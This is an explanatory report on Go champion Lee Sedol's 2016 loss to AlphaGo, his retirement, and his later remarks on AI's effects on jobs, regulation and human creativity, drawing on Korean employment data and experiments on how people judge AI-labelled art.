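# Lee Sedol's warnings about AI, work and human purpose

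## Who is Lee Sedol, and how did he come to warn about AI?

Lee Sedol is a South Korean former professional player of the board game Go. In March 2016 he lost a five-game match in Seoul to AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. He retired three years later, and since 2024 he has warned people outside Go, in talks and interviews, that they too will have to face what he faced and should prepare. Most of these statements are short, and most reach English readers through a translator, a reporter or a host with its own interests.

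### Go, and why a computer win seemed far off

Go, which Koreans call baduk, comes from China and is more than 2,500 years old. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and whoever controls more territory at the end wins.

The rules of Go are simple, but each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white. That allows up to 3^361 arrangements, or roughly 10^172, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer can work through more than a tiny fraction of these arrangements. Counting pieces gives a rough guide to who is ahead in chess, but there is no similarly quick way to judge a half-finished game of Go, because the value of a stone depends on other stones all over the board.

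Go programs were therefore weak for decades. In the early 2000s they played at an intermediate level at best, and professionals could beat them even after letting them place ten or more handicap stones on the board before play began. In *8 years later*, a post on Google's company blog, Lee (2024) recalled learning after the match that scientists had expected to wait another decade for a program as strong as AlphaGo.

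DeepMind got there sooner with neural networks, mathematical systems that learn a skill from large amounts of data. Its engineers trained AlphaGo on 30 million moves by strong players, then had it play against itself repeatedly to learn which moves won. By late 2015, AlphaGo had beaten a three-time European champion five games to none behind closed doors. These details come from an interview with Lee by Daisuke Wakabayashi and Jin Yu Young of the New York Times, which The Star republished in full as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024).

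Lee was one of the world's best players, well above the European champion. He started playing at five, turned professional at 12 and reached 9-dan, the highest rank, at 20. By 2016 he had won 18 international titles, a total only his compatriot Lee Chang-ho had passed. He was known for intuitive, creative play, which people thought would be hardest for a machine.

### The 2016 match

Lee took the invitation lightly and, by his account at the time, accepted it in five minutes. In February 2016 he told Korean journalists that he would win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst. He knew that DeepMind had been improving the program since its games against the European champion, but he didn't think four or five months was long enough to make it a threat to him. Eight years later he told the Times that he had expected fun, "but fun with the presumption that I was going to win". He had never thought machines would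 stay behind for good: "I just didn't think it was here yet." He had misjudged the timing, and his later advice to prepare early comes from that mistake.

Play began on 9 March at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, with a DeepMind engineer sitting opposite Lee to place AlphaGo's stones. Lee resigned the first game after 186 moves, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Between AlphaGo and ChatGPT* (2023), a column on what Koreans came to call the "AlphaGo Shock". He also lost the next two games, which decided the match. He won the fourth, on 13 March, after playing an unexpected white stone near the centre at move 78, which the Chinese champion Gu Li called a "divine move". Two days later he lost the fifth game, making the final score 4–1 to AlphaGo. More than 200 million people watched the match. In a 2024 interview with Google Korea, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing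 Tennis Against a Wall*, Lee remembered feeling more at ease once he was three games down and said he thought his one win "saved face".

Others have made more of that win than he has. In UNIST's *Lee Se-dol's AlphaGo Match Reminiscences*, a magazine account of his lecture at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) in South Korea, the editors treat it as proof that human adaptability and inventiveness keep their value. Jiji Press' *Go grandmaster says computers 'cannot be defeated'* (2019) reports that Lee himself attributed the win to a bug in AlphaGo's response to a tricky move. In June 2020 he said on Korean television that luck had been on his side, according to Kim's *Lee Sedol*. His modesty fits the later results, in which a version of AlphaGo that taught itself beat its predecessor 100 games to none.

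### Retirement in 2019

Lee retired from professional Go in November 2019, at 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated," according to an AFP report carried by Jiji Press. His complaint was that he could no longer be the best. Go professionals spend their childhoods and careers trying to become the best player, and after 2016 AI was stronger than any human.

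AI was probably not the only reason Lee retired. In February 2013, three years before the match, he had announced that he meant to retire within three years and move to the United States to promote Go. In the 2020 television interview, he said only that AlphaGo had influenced his decision. In 2024 he told the Times more simply that he could no longer enjoy the game and so retired, which is compatible with his earlier statements.

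Lee played his farewell match in December 2019 against another program, HanDol, from the Korean company NHN. He won the first game with a two-stone handicap in his favour, lost the second on even terms, and lost the third with the handicap restored.

### The record of his warnings

Lee wrote books, designed board games and built up a chain of Go academies for children before he started lecturing on AI. The Asia Business Daily's *9-dan Lee Sedol Becomes Professor Supporting AI Research (Comprehensive)*, from February 2025, dates those lectures to 2024, and the accessible record of his warnings is also from that year. A UNIST press release (2025) mentions a lecture there in September 2023, but it almost certainly has the year wrong, because UNIST (2024) and the advance notice, UNIST Library's *UNIPLEX Special Talk* (2024), both date that lecture to 26 September 2024. Searches of Korean and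 English sources found no other talk or interview on AI from 2023.

It is also unclear where Lee spoke his best-known line. The Times mentions "a community education fair in Seoul" but does not name it. On 16 May 2024, Lee gave the first open lecture at the Y Education Expo, a three-day fair run by the Seoul district of Yangcheon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yangcheon-gu's Another Classroom Outside the Classroom 'Y Education Expo' Draws 53,000 Visitors* (2024). The lecture followed an opening ceremony for about 500 people, including students and parents, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Encounter with Future Advanced Classrooms* (2024). The Times photographed Lee at one of his academies eleven days later. The city, season and audience all match, so this may well be the fair the Times mentions, but no source connects them and the table lists them separately.

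| Date | Setting | Host | Audience | Main point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2024 | Interview for Google Korea | Google | Korean public | People need AI, but its makers must control the speed | The Asia Business Daily |
| March 2024 | Blog post under Lee's name | Google | Readers of the company blog | Optimism, given clear principles and standards | Lee |
| 16 May 2024 | Talk at the Y Education Expo, Seoul | Yangcheon district | Students, parents, officials | Young people should know what is coming and prepare | The Asia Business Daily |
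| Before July 2024 | Talk at an unnamed education fair, Seoul | Not stated | Students and parents | Others will face what he faced, perhaps without a happy ending | The Star |
| 10 July 2024 (published) | Interview | New York Times | Newspaper readers | AI may change what people value; learn about it now | The Star |
| 26 September 2024 | Lecture and discussion, Ulsan | UNIST, mechanical engineering department | University members and local residents | Fear and heavy regulation hold Korea back | UNIST |
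| November 2024 | Lecture | Seoul National University | Not stated | Go stops being art when players imitate AI | The Asia Business Daily |

Lee made his darkest recorded remark, "It may not be a happy ending", to families at an education fair. Parents and teenagers there face choices about study and work, so a speaker has reason to be blunt with them. Lee also hedged by saying "may not". The Times quotes only two sentences of the talk, so the context is missing. If the occasion was the Yangcheon expo, the context was probably more cheerful, since the topics there included "Human Creativity and Intuition Surpassing Artificial Intelligence".

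The Times interview is the most detailed single source, but some of its language is the reporters' own. They wrote that Lee is "not a doomsayer", which seems fair given what he said elsewhere, but he did not use the phrase about himself. They also called him an AI obsessive of sorts and paraphrased his view that AI may create jobs as well as replace them.

Korean coverage does not independently confirm the wording of the interview, because the Korean press took Lee's words from the Times, with slight changes. Lee told the Times that people "used to be in awe of" creativity, originality and innovation, and that much of "that" had gone since AI came, which most naturally means that the awe has faded. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2024) opens by including creativity itself among the things that have disappeared, which is a much larger claim.

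The two March statements require a different kind of caution. Google owns the laboratory that built AlphaGo, sells AI products, and was celebrating the twentieth anniversary of its Korean office when Lee visited. He left a handwritten note looking forward to Google AI shaping "a brighter future for humanity". The blog post carries his name, but it is unclear how much of its smooth English is his own. A guest at a company's anniversary is unlikely to say much about the harm its products might do. Still, Lee used the visit to ask for AI to develop at a controlled speed and under clear rules. His optimism also did not depend on being Google's guest, because he expressed it again at UNIST six months later.

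Other hosts besides Google have had a stake in the subject. UNIST made Lee a professor in February 2025, five months after his lecture, with a term running to 2028. In March 2026 he demonstrated a Go model for Enhans, an AI startup, in the hotel where he had lost to AlphaGo, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. That July he addressed a forum for chief executives on the island of Jeju, which Jo (2026) covered in *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*. He has therefore often spoken as the guest of people who build AI, teach it or plan to use it, though this doesn't make his statements insincere.

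The UNIST lecture is the most weakly documented of the main items, though it contains Lee's most pointed remarks on regulation. Lee spoke in Korean, and the university published two accounts. The shorter one is a news report whose English quotations stay close to UNIST's Korean version, in which Lee calls the match a great turning point for himself as well as for Go. The remarks on regulation appear only in the longer magazine account, a rough translation with visible mistakes. For example, it lists Garry Kasparov as winning his 1996 match against IBM's Deep Blue with one victory and three defeats, when he had three victories and one defeat.

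The magazine's editors also mix their own commentary with Lee's. Just before his remarks on fear and regulation, they include several sentences on how slowly ChatGPT and self-driving cars have developed, without saying whose opinion this is. The gist of the regulation passage is probably right, because the editors put it in quotation marks and add that Lee stressed the point repeatedly, but the exact wording is too uncertain to base an argument on.

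## What did Lee say about jobs, the speed of change and how to prepare?

### Jobs

Lee has said little about jobs in his own words. In their 2024 interview, the New York Times reporters paraphrased him as saying that AI may replace some jobs and create others. They quoted him directly about his daughter, who was 17 and in her last year of high school. He and his daughter often talked about what she should study, and they discussed choosing "a job that won't be easily replaceable by AI", as The Star quotes him, or at least one that AI would affect less. "It's only a matter of time before AI is present everywhere," he added. He gave no date and named no job that he thought was safe.

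These remarks are hard to reconcile. If AI will be everywhere, it will eventually reach every occupation, and a student can at best look for work where it arrives late or helps workers more than it replaces them. Lee seems to have recognized this, since he was willing to settle for work that was only "less impacted".

By 2026, Lee was talking about a narrower problem, the loss of jobs for beginners. In *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람*, an August interview for the Korean business newspaper Financial News, Yeon (2026) quotes him as saying that finding work was always hard, but that more and more companies now hire no new recruits. He also called himself, with a laugh, the first person to lose a job in the age of AI. That description is loose, because he chose to leave a career that was still open to him.

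In October 2026 the Korean broadcaster KBS turned the idea into a five-part reality series, *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, in which he washes skyscraper windows and delivers yogurt drinks door to door. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) describes these as manual jobs that resist automation "for now". The title is a joke, since Lee still has his post at UNIST. But at the launch he told reporters he was still looking for something to replace Go, according to The Korea Daily's *Lee Sedol — 43-Year-Old 'Unemployed' Go Legend Hands Out Business Cards* (2026).

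### What the job figures show

Counts of layoffs that companies blame on AI are a weak test of what Lee said. A company may blame AI because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, or not mention it for fear of bad publicity. The counts also leave out people whom companies would have hired but didn't, the group Lee was talking about in 2026.

Employment figures by age better reflect those missing hires. In August 2026, South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, published a study showing that workers aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs than four years earlier. Industries with high exposure to AI, where it can do or assist much of the work, accounted for 94% of the loss. Youth employment fell by 31.4% in information services and by 16.6% in computer programming, according to Xinhua's *AI proliferation threatens S. Korean youth jobs, central bank report warns* (2026). Over the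 same period, people in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs, 173,000 of them in the highly exposed industries, according to Hong's *AI 시대, 먼저 사라진 청년 일자리* (2026).

Shrinkage in the exposed industries can't by itself explain the contrast between age groups, because older workers should have lost jobs there too. Other explanations remain possible. The Bank of Korea lists a growing preference for experienced staff, an end to the excessive hiring of the pandemic years, and remote work, which makes it harder for juniors to learn from senior colleagues. South Korea's low birth rate also matters, because fewer young people means fewer young workers, even if each one's chance of having a job stays the same.

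Unemployment rates avoid that last problem, and they also suggest that young graduates are struggling. The Bank of Korea used a broad rate that includes people who have some work but want more. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the rate was slightly lower for young university graduates than for young people with less education. Since then it has averaged 9.4% for graduates and 8.5% for the less educated group. AI taking over graduates' analytical work could explain this change, but a general preference for experienced workers could have a similar effect.

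Oh Sam-il, who leads the bank's employment research team, told reporters that it is hard to call AI the main cause. Oh thinks AI speeds up or amplifies changes in hiring that were already under way. The study's most useful comparison is between industries that use AI to replace human tasks and those that use it to assist workers. Youth employment fell sharply in the first group, but the effect in the second was limited. This doesn't prove that AI caused the difference, because industries that automate may differ from the rest in other ways. Stronger evidence would come from comparing similar firms with and without AI that hire from the same pool of applicants at the same time.

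Other Korean figures show the same pattern, but the share of losses depends a good deal on the period and the data. In July 2026 alone, highly exposed industries accounted for more than half of the jobs that young people lost, well below 94%, according to Park (2026) in *Young Korean workers hit hardest as AI automation slashes jobs*. In October the Bank of Korea also raised concerns about job quality, as more young people have gone into temporary or daily work since 2023. Jun (2026), in *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality*, reports that the bank blamed AI, rigid employment rules and growth led by semiconductors, an industry that creates few regular jobs.

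Lee's 2026 remark about beginners fits the Korean evidence better than the general claim about jobs lost and gained. It is still unclear how much of the damage is due to AI.

### A student who chose computer science

Suppose a classmate of Lee's daughter chose computer science as a safe field because the people who build AI seemed unlikely to be among the first it replaced. The student started a four-year degree in March 2025 and expects to graduate in early 2029.

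One way to measure AI's programming ability is by the longest task it can usually complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for it. For example, if that length was one hour when the student started and doubled every four months, it would double 12 times in four years and reach 4,096 hours. If it doubled every eight months, it would double six times and reach 64 hours.

| Date | The student's stage | Task length if it doubles every four months | Task length if it doubles every eight months |
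|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Start of the degree | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| March 2027 | Halfway | 64 hours, or eight working days | 8 hours, or one working day |
| Early 2029 | Graduation | About 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work | 64 hours, or eight working days |

These numbers are calculated from assumed rates and are not a forecast. A programmer's job also involves more than completing long tasks, such as working out what a customer needs and taking responsibility when a system fails. But even in the slower case, AI goes from being able to do an hour's work to more than a week's before the student applies for a first job.

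The Bank of Korea's study covers a period about as long as a degree. Someone who began studying programming in 2022 would have graduated in 2026 into a field that employed a sixth fewer young people. A student who sees this coming and switches has to make the same guess about another subject. If many students switch to the same one, they will compete for its jobs.

Choosing a job that AI can't replace means predicting what AI will be able to do in several years and how employers will respond. Lee knew Go as well as anyone alive and still misjudged AlphaGo, which shows how hard it is to predict AI's abilities. A student starting a degree is probably better off choosing a subject that leaves several careers open than preparing for a single occupation that looks safe today.

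### Controlling the speed

In the Google Korea interview in March 2024, Lee said, "The most important thing is speed control," according to The Asia Business Daily. He thought people needed AI in their lives, but that its makers should develop it at a well-controlled speed and under clear principles and standards. In the post on Google's blog that month, he repeated the point about principles and standards but didn't mention speed.

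Six months later, at UNIST, Lee emphasized different points. The physicist Kim Jae-up opened the evening with a history of computer chess. Lee then described his match and admitted that he had come to it unprepared. He explained that AI picks the most probable moves from a mass of data, while people rely on their senses and experience. Afterwards he took questions from the audience, some of them submitted in advance.

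In UNIST's roughly translated magazine account, Lee described AI as a technology meant to make people more comfortable and better off. He thought Korea had come late to AI and would suffer if it fell behind. In his view, too much fear and regulation were holding the country back, and it could become a leader if it relaxed burdensome rules and found its own strategy. He did not identify any rule he wanted to remove. UNIST also quotes him encouraging students to explore "new possibilities in the AI era".

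Lee's March and September positions can fit together. Rules can be clear without being heavy, and Lee could consistently want leading companies to slow down in building more powerful systems while wanting Korea to adopt existing ones quickly. But he seems to have wanted more for Korea than wider use. A country that sets out to lead in AI adds to the race, and every country behind the leader can give the same reason for loosening its rules. Lee did not address this. He was speaking at a science and engineering university, which may also have affected what he stressed.

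He returned to regulation in an undated conversation, recorded in LG AI Research's *AI Scientist & AI Victor*, that took place after he started teaching at UNIST in 2025. He remarked to Honglak Lee, the Korean company lab's chief scientist, that Korea had a great many regulations, and asked which ones Honglak Lee would change. Honglak Lee replied that regulation was not a major bottleneck for the lab's research and that the biggest constraint had been computing power. A company researcher has good reason to welcome lighter rules, so his answer counts against the idea that regulation held Korea back. But this is only one lab's experience, and smaller firms might answer differently.

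Lee never proposed a way to control the speed of change. He did not say who should set a limit, how to measure it, or what should happen to a company that exceeded it.

In press accounts of his 2026 appearances, Lee treats the speed of change as something to adapt to. In March, according to DigitalToday, he said he had expected something new after AlphaGo, but the "speed and destructive power" of the change were greater than he had thought. In August he told Yeon that the current period of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, might last only a few years before another stage replaced it. If he is right, people have even less time to learn each new tool before it goes out of date.

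### How to prepare

Lee's main advice is to become familiar with AI now. The Times reporters again paraphrase this advice rather than quote it, and they write that his lectures are meant to give people the warning he wishes he'd had. He bases the advice on his own experience in 2016. He told Yeon that he would still accept the match, because being the first to face AlphaGo was an honour, but that he regretted knowing so little about AI and preparing so poorly. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화* (Jang, 2026) reports that, at a conference in September 2026, he said he would advise himself ten years earlier to prepare.

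Lee thinks better preparation might have changed a lot. It might well have made the score closer, since he found a weakness in AlphaGo in the fourth game, but it could not have kept him ahead for long. After he retired, he played against newer programs at home, and he told Korea JoongAng Daily that he lost even with a two-stone handicap. When he gave himself unlimited time and the program 20 seconds, he said, he barely won. In DigitalToday's version of the same story, he recalls feeling that no amount of time would be enough. An early warning could have given him time to think about what to do once he was no longer the best.

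Lee thinks preparing for AI takes creativity and judgment as well as skill with the software. At a press conference in April 2025, he said that the key was "the ability to collaborate effectively" with AI, according to UNIST. He added that society now needs people who can create games like Go rather than people who are merely good at playing them. In his course on board game design, students ask an AI questions and then judge its answers. By July 2026, he was predicting a widening gap between people who use AI actively and those who don't, Jo reports.

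His most public example of such collaboration was the Go demonstration of 9 March 2026, ten years to the day after his first game against AlphaGo. The host, Enhans, sells AI agents to businesses and said it was organising the event to show the technology's commercial potential, according to The Korea Times' *10 years after AlphaGo, Lee Sedol meets AI again*. Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft sponsored the event.

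Lee contributed by talking with the company's chief executive. He said beginners give up on Go because it is so difficult, wondered aloud about an AI teacher, and suggested starting on a small nine-by-nine board. Five agents then took turns for about 20 minutes, drawing up requirements from the conversation, searching about 100 sources, producing designs for Lee to choose from, writing the code and launching the program. Lee played a few moves against it and judged it stronger than AlphaGo.

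According to DigitalToday, that strength came from an existing, openly available Go engine that the agents connected to their program. In the 20 minutes, they built the teaching application around it. Enhans had also prepared a database of Lee's ideas about Go and education before the event. The demonstration shows that someone who can't program can now get a working application by describing it, at least with the supplier's staff on hand and the groundwork already done.

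Lee admitted that this time it was basically true that "I didn't do anything". He had once tried to write software by himself with AI's help but got stuck, because it isn't easy "when you don't know anything". He also thought the teaching function still needed improvement. Enhans' press release, *10 Years After AlphaGo, Lee Sedol Returns* (2026), omits all of this and instead quotes him praising "a powerful collaborator that turns imagination into reality".

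His modesty raises a problem for his advice. The agents did the technical work, so he needed almost no skill with AI, but he brought 30 years of Go and a good idea of why beginners give up. Most students have nothing comparable. In the second part of the LG conversation, Lee himself observed that older people can apply AI to what they have already learned, while people in their twenties have not had time to build that foundation. He suggested starting to use AI now and sharing ideas with others, according to LG AI Research.

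Hong reports that the Bank of Korea's researchers, by contrast, recommend training young people through real work with guidance from experienced staff, instead of teaching them how to use AI in general. Students can't arrange much of that themselves, because employers have to be willing to take on beginners. In South Korea, young people's share of new hires fell from an average of 36.9% in 2014–2019 to 29.3% in 2024–2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment*.

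## What did Lee say AI does to creativity and a sense of purpose?

Lee has said he gave up professional Go because the game no longer meant to him what it once had. He has explained why in several interviews and a memoir, and his explanations together form an argument that he has never set out in one place.

### From an art to an answer sheet

Lee learned Go as an art. He told Google Korea in March 2024 that a player ponders alone and then "two people meet to create a single masterpiece," as The Asia Business Daily quotes him. On this view, the opponent is a partner as well as a rival, and how a player wins matters. Lee seems to have held this view sincerely. The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, an article on his memoir, describes how he won the fourth game against AlphaGo with a move meant to make the program miscalculate, which he would not have played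 against a human. He felt he had cheated, so he played the fifth game without trying to trick the program, and lost.

AlphaGo could not be a partner of this kind. Lee said that Go players speak of a game's rhythm and that AlphaGo had none. Playing it was like hitting a tennis ball against a wall.

AI then changed how players study. Lee told Google Korea that learning Go had come to feel like looking at an answer sheet, which had its good side but left him with many regrets. He wrote more bluntly in his memoir that Go had been a search for the best path, but became "a game with a predetermined answer" after AlphaGo. He asked what purpose a professional serves in such a game, and he stopped enjoying Go and retired.

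Lee's final point extends beyond Go. In The Star, he is quoted as saying that people "used to be in awe of creativity, originality and innovation," but much of that has disappeared since AI came.

Lee combines three separate claims: that a master loses purpose when he is no longer the best, that a craft loses meaning when a machine supplies the best answers, and that the public values creativity less. Any of them could be true without the others. For example, a professional ranked fiftieth never had the top place to lose, but may still hate studying a machine's answers, while fans admire the games as much as ever. Researchers could test the first claim by looking at how other overtaken champions have fared, the second by asking practitioners how they feel about their work, and the third by repeatedly measuring what audiences admire over the years.

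### A master who is no longer the best

Lee's complaint in 2019 was about an unbeatable opponent. In August 2026 he gave a fuller reason for retiring, according to Yeon's *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생* (2026). He had expected to inspire people by advancing the technique of Go or showing it a new direction. Once players had to understand and follow AI, he saw no chance of that, and being a professional lost its meaning. This loss is different from losing first place, because the best human player can still win tournaments but can hardly guide others when they all learn from a program that plays better.

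Few people in any occupation have that role to lose. Lee's older brother, Lee Sang Hoon, still plays professionally and trains with AI. He told the Times that professionals are studying the algorithms to close the gap, "but we are a long way away". He has kept playing with no prospect of catching up soon, though it is unclear from the interview whether he does so because he enjoys it or because it is how he earns a living.

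Chess players have lived with stronger machines for longer than Go players have. The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling* contrasts Lee with Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, who take a calmer view. Carlsen has called AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that also plays chess, his hero. He became world champion when computers were already stronger than any human, so he never expected, as Lee had, to be the best player, human or machine. The loss may therefore be hardest for people who trained before the machines caught up. Famous champions are a poor sample, though, because reporters rarely interview the players who gave up. Lee told Google Korea that in another life he would learn Go and could enjoy it, but was no longer sure he would turn professional.

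In his conversation with Honglak Lee, published by LG AI Research, Lee Sedol called it frightening that the meaning of 30 years' work "can be lost in an instant", and he thought something similar was likely in all industries. "An instant" is an exaggeration, since he kept playing for more than three years after the match.

Lee's forecast also assumes that other people find meaning in work the way he did. A nurse may find it in caring for patients and an accountant in supporting a family, and neither needs to be better than every machine. They could still lose that meaning if employers stopped needing them, but because they had lost their jobs, not because a machine was better at the work. The forecast is more plausible for researchers, composers and others who measure themselves by what they add to their field.

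Lee's own experience has also been less bleak than his remark about 30 years suggests. He told Honglak Lee that he didn't regret retiring, and that people need not fear if they work with AI instead of clinging to the past. He told Yeon that when he retired, he had no idea he would write books or design board games. He found these pursuits by trying many things, including some he wasn't good at, though none has yet replaced Go for him.

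### A craft with the answers at hand

Go doesn't strictly have an answer sheet, because no computer can solve the game exactly. The move a program chooses is an estimate, and a stronger program may choose a different one. In practice this hardly helps human players, who will nearly always be wrong when they disagree with the program.

Lee told Yeon that art has no right answer and ought not to have one. Go always had winners and losers, and some moves were always better than others, but it felt open because nobody could say for certain which moves were best. A craft with a clear measure of success is exposed to this kind of loss in a way that novel-writing, for example, is not. A Go program can show that a move loses, but even if a machine wrote a better-selling novel, it couldn't show that another writer's ending was a mistake.

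Some of Lee's remarks suggest that AI did not take creativity out of Go. In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human choosing its move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had thought the program only calculated probabilities, but that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." His memoir also credits AlphaGo with new moves that convention had kept humans from considering. If he is right, there was still plenty left to invent in Go, but AI was now doing the inventing. At UNIST in 2024, he again described AI as picking probable moves, and he has not explained how the two descriptions fit together.

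Lee Changho, an older champion whose total of international titles Lee Sedol never passed, gave the most direct reply to the answer-sheet complaint when the two men spoke to more than 200 students and citizens at UNIST on 6 May 2026. He distinguished between "seeing the answer and understanding the path that leads to it", according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Decade After AlphaGo... Lee Sedol and Lee Changho* (2026). A Go program shows which move it prefers and how likely it thinks a win is, but it doesn't explain why, so the player still has something to figure out. Lee Sedol made the related point that what matters is whether a person can look at the answer and form new questions. This emphasis also suited UNIST, which was using the event to introduce a department where students build their studies around their own questions.

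Lee had wanted to find moves first, and understanding a move after the machine has found it is still a smaller thing. But his view of the craft has softened. Jang reports that Lee said in September 2026 that a player who understands about three in ten of AI's moves can be a top player, and that after years of study people had begun to play a distinctly human kind of Go again. The best players may now be getting past the stage of treating AI's moves as an answer sheet.

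Better or more original games would not show that players still find Go meaningful, because people can do joyless work very well. A survey comparing professionals who trained before 2016 with those who trained later would be better evidence. Without one, the evidence is mostly what a few prominent players have said about themselves.

The artist Trevor Paglen raised the same worry about other fields at a forum in Seoul in November 2026. He asked what happens to the joy of figuring things out when AI can solve problems that take people years. He thought artists had an advantage because "changing the game is the game that we play," according to Park Yuna (2026), in *If AI can find the answers, what's left for us*. A Go professional can't change the rules and still be playing Go. Lee now designs board games and teaches others to design them, which is work that has no established answers yet.

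### Whether the public still admires creativity

Lee gave no evidence that people feel less awe than they used to, and The Decoder called the claim "anecdotal". The same article reports Kasparov's view that AI hasn't hurt chess and that people are still interested in human players. This suggests that interest hasn't collapsed, but fans may still feel less awe if they follow a match for the rivalry and think less of the moves than they once did.

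Psychologists have studied a related question by showing people the same work and telling some that a human made it and others that AI did. Since the work is identical, any difference in their responses comes from what they believe about its maker. In an early example, *Defending humankind* (2023), Millet, Buehler and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants found the same art less creative and felt less awe when it was labelled as made by AI.

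*Less Awe-some Art*, by White and Ponce de Leon of Columbia Business School, is the most direct recent test of awe. It reports five studies with 1,598 people, all preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Petrova (2026) describes each study in *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*. The first two measured viewers' empathy for the people depicted in paintings. The third used poems and added a question about wonder and amazement. In the fourth, passers-by in an office lobby looked at a painting of disaster survivors and could then give part of their payment to charity. The fifth used a painting of tsunami survivors and asked people whether the work felt vast and whether it challenged how they saw the world.

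In all three studies that measured awe, people reported less of it when they thought AI had made the work. In the lobby, they were also less likely to donate. Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed* attributes the drop to viewers no longer searching for meaning when they don't imagine a mind behind the work. Neither account gives the size of the drop. The paintings also showed suffering, where a human witness may matter more than in a cheerful landscape.

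The evidence on music is less clear. In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) played three songs with Norwegian lyrics to 400 British and American listeners who didn't know the language. Half read that the performers were human musicians and half that they were AI models. When the description was otherwise neutral, the AI label lowered scores by 3.5 points on a 100-point index that combines wonder and transcendence with gentler feelings such as nostalgia. The 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 8.3 points to a rise of 1.2, so the effect could be moderate or absent. Reading that a human musician had behaved immorally lowered the same index by 6.9 points. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of AI music and also found mixed effects, including one experiment in which listeners reported more positive emotion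 when the music was labeled as AI.

Most other experiments did not measure awe. *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence* (2025) comes fairly close, because it measured how moving people found a set of artworks, along with liking and sincerity. It reports an overall effect of 0.22 standard deviations, but its averages and spreads imply about 0.7.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, asked people in all three of their studies how much they liked paintings, and in the third also how pleasant and interesting they found them. In the second study, students who saw each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number rated paintings labelled "AI" 0.11 points lower on a seven-point scale. Students who had at least five seconds and instructions to consider the meaning rated them 0.45 points lower. This fits Columbia's explanation, since the label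 lowered ratings more when people had time to think about the work.

People show a similar preference when judging writing. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, had people judge literary passages with no labels, true labels or false ones. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 experiments and found that readers rated writing lower even when they believed AI had only helped. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans*, from the news aggregator Particle.news.

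| Study | People | Work | Effect of the AI label | Measures awe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Less Awe-some Art* | 1,598 in five studies | Paintings, poems | Less awe and empathy | Yes, in three studies |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues | 400 | Songs | 3.5 points lower out of 100, not significant | In part: wonder and transcendence |
| *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence* | 92 | Visual art | 4.47 against 5.12 overall | No, but asks how moving the art is |
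| Wang and colleagues, first study | 65 | Paintings | 4.87 against 5.29 out of 7, or 0.42 standard deviations | No, liking |
| Haverals and Martin | 556 | Literary passages | 13.7 percentage points in favour of the human label (Cohen's h = 0.28, a small effect) | No, preference |
| Raj and colleagues | 27,491 in 16 experiments | Creative writing | 6.2% lower on average | No, evaluation of the writing |

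These results count against the simplest reading of Lee's claim, that people no longer care about human creativity, because it still matters to them whether a person made something. But the experiments compare two labels at one time, and Lee was describing a change over time. Suppose people in 2015 rated their awe at a painting at 70 out of 100, and similar people in 2026 rate theirs at 60 if they think a human painted it and 50 if they think AI did. An experiment in 2026 would show the ten-point gap between the labels but not the ten-point fall since 2015. Detecting that fall would require asking similar people the same question over many years.

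A few researchers have tested whether AI art lowers the standing of human artists. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) showed 470 Americans art labeled as made by either AI or a human. The AI label reduced appreciation of the art but did not significantly change what people thought of art careers. One short session is weak evidence of how years of living with AI might affect people. The result of an older study, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023), runs counter to Lee's view. People gave a human artist more credit for work made with AI's help after they had considered art that AI made alone.

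People's stated values may also differ from their behavior. Abel, of Bowdoin College, gave 654 people the start of a short story and asked how much money or work they would give to read the rest. Readers rated the story lower when it was labeled as AI-written, but they spent as long reading it and offered as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

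Outside the laboratory, pictures often have no label, so people have to guess whether a human or AI made them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures were made by humans. The median score was 60%, against 50% for guessing. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and this was as true of AI pictures as of human ones. Of the people who most disliked AI art, at least a third chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a human had made it.

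The answers to this 2024 test suggest that people still associate beauty with a human maker, even when a human didn't make the work, though the participants were readers of one blog and don't represent the general public. If people learn to distrust that association, they may start to withhold admiration from human work too, which would be close to the change Lee described.

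## Does what happened in Go show what will happen elsewhere?

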